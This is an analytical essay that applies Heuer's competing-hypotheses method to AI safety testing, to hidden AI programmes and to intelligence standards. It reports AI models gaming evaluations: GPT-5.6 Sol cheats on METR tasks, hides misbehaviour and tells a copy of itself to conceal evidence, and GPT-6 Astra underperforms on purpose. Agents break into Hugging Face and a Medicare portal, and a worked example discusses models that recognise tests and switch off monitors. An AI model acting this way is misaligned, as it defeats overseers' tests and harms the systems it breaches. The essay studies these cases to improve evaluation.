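The fever comparison comes from Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who developed a method for difficult intelligence problems called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describes it in a chapter also called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. He thought that most analysts choose the answer that seems likeliest and then look for evidence that supports it. They usually find plenty, because much of the evidence would fit other answers too. Heuer has analysts compare all the hypotheses at once, in eight steps:

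1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group whose members think differently. Keep a hypothesis that merely lacks support, and drop only those with evidence against them.
2. List the evidence, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but have not seen.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, or irrelevant to it.
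4. Reword or add hypotheses where necessary. Remove evidence that does not help to separate them, but keep a record of it.
5. Work down the columns and try to reject each hypothesis. The likeliest is usually the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour.
6. Find the few items that decide the result, and consider what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
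7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not only the winner.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

Heuer illustrates the matrix with invented evidence on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation has no diagnostic value, because he might say the same thing whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents have some diagnostic value, because they would be more likely if Iraq were preparing an attack.

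The first two steps matter most when somebody may be hiding something. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no sign that it would do so soon. Heuer argues that ACH would have made analysts list the possibility that India was secretly preparing a test, then ask whether they could expect to see any sign of it. If not, the lack of signs was poor evidence that India had no such plan.

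### A model that passes a safety test

Suppose testers give an AI agent a job on a company's servers, where a monitoring program slows the agent down. The agent fails the test if it switches the monitor off without permission. It leaves the monitor alone and passes.

There are at least four explanations. The model may be safe, meaning it could switch the monitor off but would not do so without permission, even in real work. It may be incapable, meaning it would switch the monitor off but lacks the skill. It may be under-elicited, meaning it has the skill and would use it, but the testers' instructions or tools failed to bring it out. Or it may have recognised the test and behaved well only for that reason. A safe model may also recognise the test, but that does not change what it does.

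If a safe model would pass 95% of the time and an unsafe model that recognises tests would pass 90% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 95/90, or about 1.06. A reader who thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test should now think it 51% likely to be safe. If the unsafe model would pass only 30% of the time, because it does not recognise the test, the same pass has a ratio of 95/30, or about 3.2, and the probability rises to 76%.

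Running more tests of the same kind helps little. Even if the results were independent, 20 passes with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 each would together provide only about as much evidence as one pass with a ratio of 3.2. The results probably would not be independent, because a model that recognises one test is likely to recognise similar ones.

The matrix below adds four more observations of the same model. For each cell, Heuer suggests asking how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and the percentages are invented answers to that question. C means consistent (50% or more), I means inconsistent (between 10% and 50%), and II means highly inconsistent (10% or less). The last row counts one point for each I and two for each II.

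| Evidence | Safe | Incapable | Under-elicited | Recognised the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | C, 95% | C, 95% | C, 90% | C, 90% |
| Developer calls the model safe | C, 90% | C, 90% | C, 90% | C, 90% |
| Model wrote that this might be a test | C, 50% | C, 50% | C, 50% | C, 75% |
| Switched off a similar monitor when told to | C, 80% | II, 5% | II, 10% | C, 60% |
| Left the monitor alone in a disguised test | C, 95% | C, 95% | C, 90% | I, 30% |
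| Inconsistency score | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first three rows, including the pass itself, are consistent with every hypothesis, so an analyst following Heuer would probably remove them. The model switched off a similar monitor when testers told it to, which counts heavily against the incapable and under-elicited hypotheses. Testers copied the disguised test from real work and removed signs of testing, so its result counts against the hypothesis that the model recognised the test. No evidence counts against the safe hypothesis, so it ranks first.

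Applying Bayes' rule to the percentages gives a finer comparison. If each hypothesis starts at 25%, its updated probability is 25% multiplied by all the percentages in its column, divided by the sum of these products across the four columns. The results are 66% for safe, 22% for recognised the test, 7% for under-elicited and 4% for incapable. The pass alone would have raised the safe hypothesis from 25% to only about 26%.

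The letters and percentages favour the same hypothesis here, but the letters lose information. The model's remark that it might be in a test is one and a half times as likely under the recognition hypothesis as under the safe one, yet both cells contain a C. The inconsistency scores also ignore the starting probabilities. Together, the five observations favour the safe hypothesis over the recognition one by about 3 to 1. A reader who began by thinking recognition three times as likely should end up undecided between them, but the scores would still favour the safe hypothesis.

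Heuer's sixth step shows how much the conclusion depends on the disguised test. If the disguise was poor and an unsafe model would have recognised this test too, the unsafe model's chance of passing rises from 30% to 90%. The safe and recognition hypotheses then each have a probability of about 46%.

### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

Testers can test for a dangerous skill by openly asking a model to use it. If the model succeeds, they can almost rule out the hypothesis that it lacks the skill. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, the testers may have used poor tools, or the model may have failed on purpose. The last possibility is realistic, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers told it to.

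A second team could test whether a model is incapable or under-elicited by working with it for longer, giving it better tools or training it further on the task. A sharp improvement would mean the first team had missed something. If strong teams repeatedly failed, it would be more likely that the model is incapable, though another team might still succeed.

Disguised tests help separate a safe model from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests with logs of its real work would also help. A bad result would be more informative than a good one. On the figures in the matrix, a safe model would fail the disguised test 5% of the time and a model that normally recognises tests would fail it 70% of the time, so a failure would be 14 times as likely under the recognition hypothesis.

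### Signs that models recognise tests

Some evidence already supports the recognition hypothesis. In a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), which OpenAI had given access to the model's raw chain of thought, observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment. In the attack on Hugging Face the following month, OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, so they apparently knew they were being scored.

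METR did not report how often Sol recognised a test, and a model can recognise a test without behaving better because of it. A developer's tests would need to measure both before anyone could replace the 90% and 30% in the matrix with measured figures.

METR also observed Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour. It found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and shared the incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. But the misbehaviour was fairly open, so catching it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would catch a model that hid its misbehaviour skilfully.

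METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because a cleaner record would fit both a model that had become safer and one that had learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR thinks traditional pre-release tests cannot settle which explanation is right, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

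### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol's cheating also made its abilities hard to measure. When METR tried to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

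| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate of Sol's time horizon is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. On the lowest estimate, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

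Sol's cheating attempts have little diagnostic value for judging what it can do without cheating. Sol may have cheated because it could not solve the task, or because it could solve the task but found a shortcut easier. METR would probably understate Sol's ability by counting every attempt as a failure and overstate it by counting every attempt as a success. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Repeating the tasks after closing the loopholes would better distinguish the two explanations. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

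METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, so the judgment rests mostly on evidence from outside METR's own test. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

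### Trials with intelligence analysts

Heuer described ACH as "proven", and official American and British handbooks recommend it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day of training and used ACH. The others used whatever approach they liked.

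The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population. They also knew 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe was the Conda, with a probability of 46%.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
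| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered diagnosticity | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested the sensitivity of the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH made analysts more likely to consider diagnosticity and sensitivity, but it did not make them noticeably more accurate. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction.

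Ignoring the tribes' shares of the population was a serious error in this task. On the 12 facts alone, the man was slightly more likely to be from the Acanda tribe (36%) than from the Conda (33%). But the Acanda made up only 5% of the population and the Conda 30%, so he was much more likely to be Conda. Heuer's eight steps include no instruction about such starting probabilities.

Most of the trained analysts also ignored Heuer's rule of judging hypotheses only by the evidence inconsistent with them. Only 5 of 25 followed it, while 19 counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence. Dhami and colleagues regard counting both as an improvement because it uses all the relevant information. It also means that they tested ACH as analysts apply it after brief training, which may differ from the method Heuer designed.

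Trials of ACH with other groups have also found little benefit. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates evidence from human sources with Admiralty grades. Since the cases had no known answers, they tested whether people's probabilities were consistent with one another and with their own interpretations of the grades. People who used ACH did no better than people without a technique. Both groups changed their beliefs too little in response to the evidence, and the ACH group treated evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as if it favoured one.

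Karvetski and Mandel also summarise an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as independent evidence. This is the same error as counting a repeated report twice. The matrix encourages this error because it gives each item its own row and doesn't require analysts to record whether two rows share an origin.

The layout of the matrix may also be a problem. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 161 university students and staff the same evidence in three formats. Relying only on supporting evidence led to one answer, and taking account of conflicting evidence led to another. With Heuer's matrix, 61.8% chose the first answer, compared with 39.2% when hypotheses were in rows and evidence in columns, and 67.3% with plain paragraphs. Putting hypotheses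 in rows may help because readers can take in all the evidence on one hypothesis before moving to the next.

In a second study for the same paper, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets used Heuer's layout. About two thirds (66.1%) balanced supporting and conflicting evidence, 19.4% relied only on supporting evidence, and 14.5% relied only on conflicting evidence. The bias Heuer wanted to correct may therefore be less common among analysts than he feared. The paper notes that neither study tested the whole method.

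### The case for ACH

Heuer claimed that ACH improves the odds of a right answer, not that it always produces one. He also claimed that the matrix leaves a record of the evidence and how the analyst interpreted it. When two analysts disagree, they can find the cell where they differ. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2006), Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared the method with less formal approaches in 2000 and found that it had a significant advantage.

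The trials also gave people the hypotheses and the evidence at the start. The scenario in the 2019 trial named all four hypotheses, and 23 of the 25 trained analysts and all 25 untrained ones identified them. The trial therefore could not show whether ACH helps people think of possibilities they would otherwise have missed, which was the purpose of ACH in Heuer's example of the Indian nuclear test.

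Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are harder than the one they set, and they see no reason to expect ACH to help with those if it does not help with a simple one. This is a good argument about weighing evidence, but it does not apply to generating hypotheses, because their task did not test that. When a model passes a safety test, generating hypotheses, the first step of Heuer's method, may be the most useful one, because someone has to list the possibility that the model recognised the test before anyone can look for evidence of it.

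### The Bayesian alternative

An analyst can keep Heuer's list of hypotheses and his matrix but replace the letters with probabilities and combine them by Bayes' rule, as in the safety test example. This takes account of starting probabilities and of evidence for a hypothesis as well as against it. Small differences between hypotheses also have a small effect, even when both cells would have contained the same letter.

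There is some evidence that analysts can learn this way of reasoning quickly. In a 2015 experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, analysts judged the probabilities of two hypotheses and then chose between them. Before training, 53% chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable in all eight problems. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did. These percentages measure whether analysts' choices matched their own probabilities, and do not establish that the training would make them more accurate on real cases.

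Bayesian analysis also needs numbers that may be unknown, such as how often an unsafe model would pass a disguised test. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the items of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, so an analyst must group related items or adjust for the overlap. Where a number is uncertain, the analyst can calculate the result for a range of values. If an unsafe model that normally recognises tests would pass the disguised one between 10% and 50% of the time, and the other figures in the matrix stay the same, the probability that the model is safe lies between 58% and 78%.

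## Denial and deception in national and corporate AI programmes

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test misleads its testers, and governments and companies can mislead on purpose. Denial means hiding true information, and deception means supplying false or misleading information. Smugglers who take American AI chips to China do both. In press reports reviewed by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, most of the Chinese sellers quoted said they use overseas shell companies, which hide the buyer. They also relabel shipments as tea or toys, which gives customs officers false information.

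Analysts may also lack evidence because nobody has looked for it or because the subject is hard to measure. From the outside, they cannot distinguish either case from successful denial.

### What an empty file shows

Missing evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that the analyst would have seen the evidence if the claim were true. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret AI data centre, and a search finds nothing. If the search had a 70% chance of finding such a site, the probability that the site exists falls to about 3%, but if the search had only a 10% chance, the probability falls to about 9%.

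Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* considers whether a Chinese military complex might hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Webster found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but added that a government committed to a covert programme would try to conceal any evidence. That is a good reason to give the lack of evidence little weight, but not to treat it as a sign of a programme, because a search would also find nothing if the complex had no data centre.

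### Four checklists

American intelligence training sets out four checklists for analysts who suspect deception:

1. **Motive, opportunity and means.** Would the other side gain from deceiving us? Does it have a channel for doing so, and could it keep the story going?
2. **Past practice.** Has it deceived people before, in similar circumstances?
3. **Control of the source.** Could it control the source, or decide what the source sees?
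4. **Evaluation of the evidence.** How accurate is each source, and do independent sources agree?

The Soviet biological weapons programme would have raised suspicion on all four. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that also made civilian medicines and so had an innocent reason to own fermenters and employ microbiologists. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. They were relying on doctors and records that the Soviet government had let them see.

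American agencies suspected the laboratory, but Western governments did not grasp the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. After the Soviet Union collapsed, researchers mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Anthrax caught from meat would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

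Iraq in 2002 would have raised the same suspicions, so analysts were right to consider deception, but they were wrong to explain away inspections that found nothing. Finding weapons would have raised the probability of a programme, so finding none must lower it. For example, an analyst who was 80% sure of a programme and thought inspectors had a 40% chance of finding it should have dropped to 71% after one empty inspection, and to 59% after a second independent one.

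The first three checklists establish whether deception is plausible, which it nearly always is for a rival government. Only the fourth tests the evidence. Analysts can guard against the Iraq mistake by writing down, before a search, how much an empty result would lower their estimate.

### What outsiders infer about China's AI

Americans disagree about whether China has a motive to hide a leading AI project. Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, said of Chinese AI developers that "their best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should assume so at all times (The Washington Times, 2025). Evidence cannot change an assumption that people hold at all times. Lohn (2026) told the same commission that it was a mistake to project America's fixation on the most advanced models onto China. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee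 that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI but want to use AI widely across the economy, citing national programmes such as "AI Plus". These programmes show where China wants to use AI, but Beijing would presumably publish the same plans even if it also had a secret project.

Chip flows give a rough idea of how much computing power China has. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That would be between 1% and 40% of the computing power China added for training models that year. The range is wide because researchers mostly see the deals that went wrong or that somebody talked about. Three of the reported cases involved servers worth $120 million, $103 million and $390 million. The first covered 2,400 chips, or $50,000 each. At that price, the three would add up to about 12,000 chips.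 If all three shipments reached China that year, CNAS's lower figure would leave almost no room for unnoticed smuggling.

Legal sales are harder to interpret. Lohn reported in April 2026 that, according to the US commerce secretary, China had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington had recently allowed it to import. This fits three explanations: Beijing may have told companies to buy Chinese chips, the companies may have had enough smuggled ones, or they may have wanted fewer chips than Americans expected.

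Procurement records show what Chinese institutions want to buy. Mulvenon (2025) told a Senate committee that the Chinese military is building its command systems around AI, which requires vast numbers of chips, and that ample public evidence shows it already uses such systems. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in government documents about data centres in Xinjiang, in western China. Such documents are useful because officials write them to get projects built, not to impress foreigners, but the officials running the most secret projects are the least likely to publish them.

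Published models show the minimum capability of Chinese developers. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI surprised Silicon Valley with Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). By mid-September it had fallen to ninth as American companies released new models. A company cannot easily fake a model that outsiders can test, so Kimi K3 is good evidence of Moonshot's minimum capability. It does not show whether Moonshot has a better unreleased model.

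Government assessments may draw on secret sources as well as public ones. The US intelligence agencies' annual public report, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), lists AI first among technological challenges. It uses information up to 14 March, four months before Kimi K3 appeared. In the foreword, ODNI offers policymakers further detail in a classified setting, so a project's absence from the public report does not show that the agencies know nothing about it.

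### The accusation of copying

In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Distillation is a common technique, but American companies' terms forbid customers to use it to build rival models. Moon's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has admitted that his company xAI trained on OpenAI's outputs. Evidence of distillation alone therefore does not show that a company is following a national strategy.

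The agencies allege that the companies practised denial by sending requests through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" to hide the requests' country of origin, spreading the work over pools of paid accounts, and removing identifying information. These tactics are better evidence that the companies knew they were breaking the rules than that the Chinese government was involved. On government involvement, the agencies state only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and they do not give their evidence alongside the judgment. Awareness is also much weaker than direction, since officials could know about a common industry practice without having ordered it.

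The agencies also conclude, from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development. They estimate the scale at billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) since late 2024. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. The token count therefore does not establish the agencies' conclusion, but they may still be right, because well-chosen examples of reasoning can matter far more than their volume suggests, particularly late in training.

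The agencies' account of DeepSeek contains inconsistent dates. They write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and that it released R1 in early 2025. But the 12 models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek updated during 2025, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, so training on it would not extract anything secret. These look like errors in compiling the lists. They do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to check the other details before relying on them.

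The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it omits the cost of acquiring the copied data. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Many readers mistook it for the whole cost, so the confusion was at least partly a misunderstanding rather than a deception by DeepSeek.

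If the accusation is correct, a company that copied part of its model's ability would need fewer chips and less original research to reach the same score. A strong published Chinese model would then be weaker evidence of hidden resources, such as a large secret stock of chips.

The agencies advise American companies to deceive suspected copiers by subtly altering the answers they receive. Companies can also send suspects to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An outside researcher who sends thousands of similar questions around the clock through the same public interfaces may look like a copier, and would then be measuring a model that ordinary customers do not get.

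### The chance of finding a hidden data centre

Large AI data centres use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, which their cooling equipment often reveals. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how these signs fade as a site gets smaller. They measured size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How it looks from above |
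|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Like many commercial buildings |

Joshua Clymer, whose work Koopmanschap and Barten use, wrote a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Four sites are too few to show that small ones are undetectable, since a program that finds 40% of them would still miss all four about 13% of the time. The sites above 10 MW were not hidden, so the result does not show how likely the program is to detect a concealed site.

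Koopmanschap and Barten do not give an overall probability of detection. They think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents but do not rule it out. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW, which some aircraft carrier reactors can supply. A government could therefore power such a site without drawing on the public grid. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centres or training spread over many small sites.

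Counting chips gives a rough limit on the size of a hidden site. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. On that estimate, the largest hidden site could hold no more than about a million chips, and would probably hold far fewer, because the missing chips are unlikely to belong to one owner.

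The AI Futures Project estimated how much computing power China could secretly divert if it and the United States agreed to limit AI. According to a comment on the project's post *Additional research for Plan A*, China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States enforces the deal competently and that China starts its effort a year before the deal. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is within that range only if the world has more than 100 million by then. The project expects the world's computing power to grow that much, so the estimate does not describe what China could hide today.

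Combining detection methods improves the odds of finding a site if the methods fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance of finding a site would together have a 66% chance. But putting a site underground and giving it its own reactor would defeat both satellites and power monitoring. As in the Soviet case, the best chance of finding it may be a human source. A secret project needs engineers and suppliers, and Scher and Thiergart list spies, leaks and whistleblowers among the ways to find one, though a smaller project employs fewer people who could talk.

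### What AI companies can hide

Companies practise denial mainly by withholding models and test results, often for legitimate reasons. For example, hiding a model's full reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but also prevents outsiders from checking that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

The checklists for motive and past practice will nearly always raise suspicion of a company with a product to sell, so they do little to distinguish deceptive companies from honest ones. Who controls the source matters more, because the company holds most of the records.

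Companies may also not know what their own models have done. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began searching its old test records for other break-ins. It told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company had said the week before that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, which covered about 50 million gigabytes of data. OpenAI was probably silent about many of these incidents before the search because it did not know about them.

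Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported. This is more reassuring if the review would have caught most break-ins. Anthropic could measure the share it catches by adding transcripts of known break-ins and counting how many its reviewers flag.

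### The Medicare portal

One of the incidents that OpenAI found was a breach of a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into the website and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the dates from them.

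| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | The agent had broken in, and OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The agency that runs Medicare had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office did not know |

The three-month delay has three obvious explanations: OpenAI concealed the breach, was slow to detect it, or had a poor process for reporting it. Each period of the delay needs a separate explanation.

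The first period is consistent with slow detection. OpenAI found the breach in a review spanning billions of test and training runs, and the agency had not noticed it either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. However, OpenAI supplied the date of discovery, and its staff had recorded the incident "by" 12 August, so some of them may have known earlier.

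The second period is the hardest to explain. Permanent concealment is very unlikely, because OpenAI sent an email reporting a breach that nobody else had noticed. If a company that wanted to hide the breach forever would send such an email 2% of the time, and a company with a poor process would send it 90% of the time, the email favours a poor process over permanent concealment by 45 to 1. But a company that only wanted to delay bad news would also report the breach eventually, so the email does little to distinguish deliberate delay from a poor process.

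OpenAI had a motive for delay, since it was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face and launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, days before it wrote to Australia. It attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the inquiry that staff had wanted to understand more before contacting anyone, and had treated the breach as a technical matter. He apologised and called the response "not good enough". His admission is weaker evidence against deliberate delay than it sounds, because a company that had delayed on purpose would probably also admit to incompetence, which is less damaging.

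The email also fits both explanations. OpenAI sent it to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and described a "security vulnerability" that its model had identified. A company trying to play down a break-in might write that way, but so might security engineers who report flaws every day. OpenAI disclosed that the model had read internal files and created a test file on the server, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The email arrived at 2.42 am in Canberra, which was 9.42 am in San Francisco, so the hour is not suspicious.

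In October, OpenAI told New South Wales within 48 hours about another break-in. Kwon credited new monitoring that raises an alarm during tests, and said that the company now notifies victims before it fully understands what happened. The quick report suggests that OpenAI had not needed 29 days to establish the basic facts. But the public anger over Medicare would have made even a company that had delayed on purpose report quickly.

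The government's own process accounts for most of the third period. The agency's security staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and rated the impact "low". On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent, so the government also wanted some control over when the public found out. The tabled documents are fairly credible on these points because they embarrass the government that released them.

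OpenAI's internal messages from 12 August to 10 September would help to show whether it deliberately delayed in the second period, particularly if someone proposed telling Australia and a manager told them to wait. Investigators could also compare when OpenAI notified the other 100 or so organisations. If it quickly told those that had already noticed an intrusion but took longer to tell those that had not, deliberate delay would become much more likely.

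## What Directive 203 requires, and whether it can be applied consistently

Directive 203 sets the rules that American intelligence analysts follow so that other people can check their reasoning. It dates from 2007 and took its current form in 2015. It covers all finished analysis, from daily crisis reports to national estimates, but agencies may take a report's purpose and deadline into account when they apply it.

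### The five standards

The five standards closely follow the 2004 Act. Finished analysis must be:

1. **Objective.** Analysts must be aware of their own assumptions, use methods that reveal bias, and consider contrary information. An earlier judgment should not hold them back when new developments call for a different one.
2. **Independent of political consideration.** Analysts must not shape an assessment to suit an audience, agenda or policy.
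3. **Timely.** The assessment must arrive while the reader can still act on it.
4. **Based on all available sources.** Analysts should also identify important gaps and work with the people who collect intelligence to fill them.
5. **Consistent with nine standards of tradecraft**, the intelligence term for the craft of doing the work.

These standards can conflict. The 2002 estimate on Iraq met a tight deadline partly because it did not go through an outside review that might have brought in contrary views.

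### The nine tradecraft standards

| | Standard | What it asks of the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods |
| 2 | Uncertainty | Say how likely each major judgment is, how firm its basis is, and why it is uncertain |
| 3 | Evidence, assumptions and judgments | Make clear which statements are which |
| 4 | Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible hypotheses |
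| 5 | Relevance | Address matters that bear on the reader's decisions, and explain the implications |
| 6 | Argument | Put the main message first, support each judgment, and acknowledge significant contrary information |
| 7 | Change | Say whether major judgments differ from earlier ones, and why |
| 8 | Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the information allows, without avoiding difficult ones |
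| 9 | Visual information | Use tables, maps or charts where they are clearer than text |

ODNI says analysts "should" do most of these things. It uses "must" only for a few rules, such as the fixed list of probability terms and the ban on stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence.

The third standard divides a report's statements into three kinds. Underlying intelligence is the information analysts started with. An assumption is a supposition they use to frame or support an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion they draw from the other two. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the evidence. They should also explain what would follow if it were wrong.

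METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate the distinction. The evidence was a record of which tasks Sol completed and where it cheated. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures or as successes was an assumption, and the estimate depended heavily on it. METR met the third standard by publishing the results under both assumptions.

Evidence and judgment can be hard to separate. A translator of an intercepted call makes judgments about wording, but the analyst receives the transcript as evidence.

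The fourth standard matters most when a judgment is very uncertain, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have serious effects. Analysts should discuss matters such as how likely an alternative explanation is, what it assumes and what it would mean for American interests, rather than write only that it "cannot be excluded". They should also name indicators, which are observations that would make the alternative more or less likely. For example, the price of smuggled chips would be a useful indicator of why Chinese companies had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington allowed them, since it should stay high if the companies want more chips than they can get. The directive does not prescribe a method for comparing hypotheses, so Heuer's matrix is only one option.

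Under the seventh standard, analysts must state whether a major judgment is new, unchanged or different from earlier published analysis. If it is different, they should explain whether new information or different reasoning caused the change. Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk went from "very low" in July 2026 to "low" in August, and readers would need this explanation to know whether the model or the company's thinking had changed. The directive does not mention a third cause, a change in definition such as Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold for weapons. Analysts must also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

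This standard could discourage analysts from changing their minds, because reversing last year's judgment requires an argument that managers will examine closely, while repeating it takes only a sentence. The objectivity standard encourages the opposite, but nobody appears to have measured which standard has more effect.

### Amendments and training

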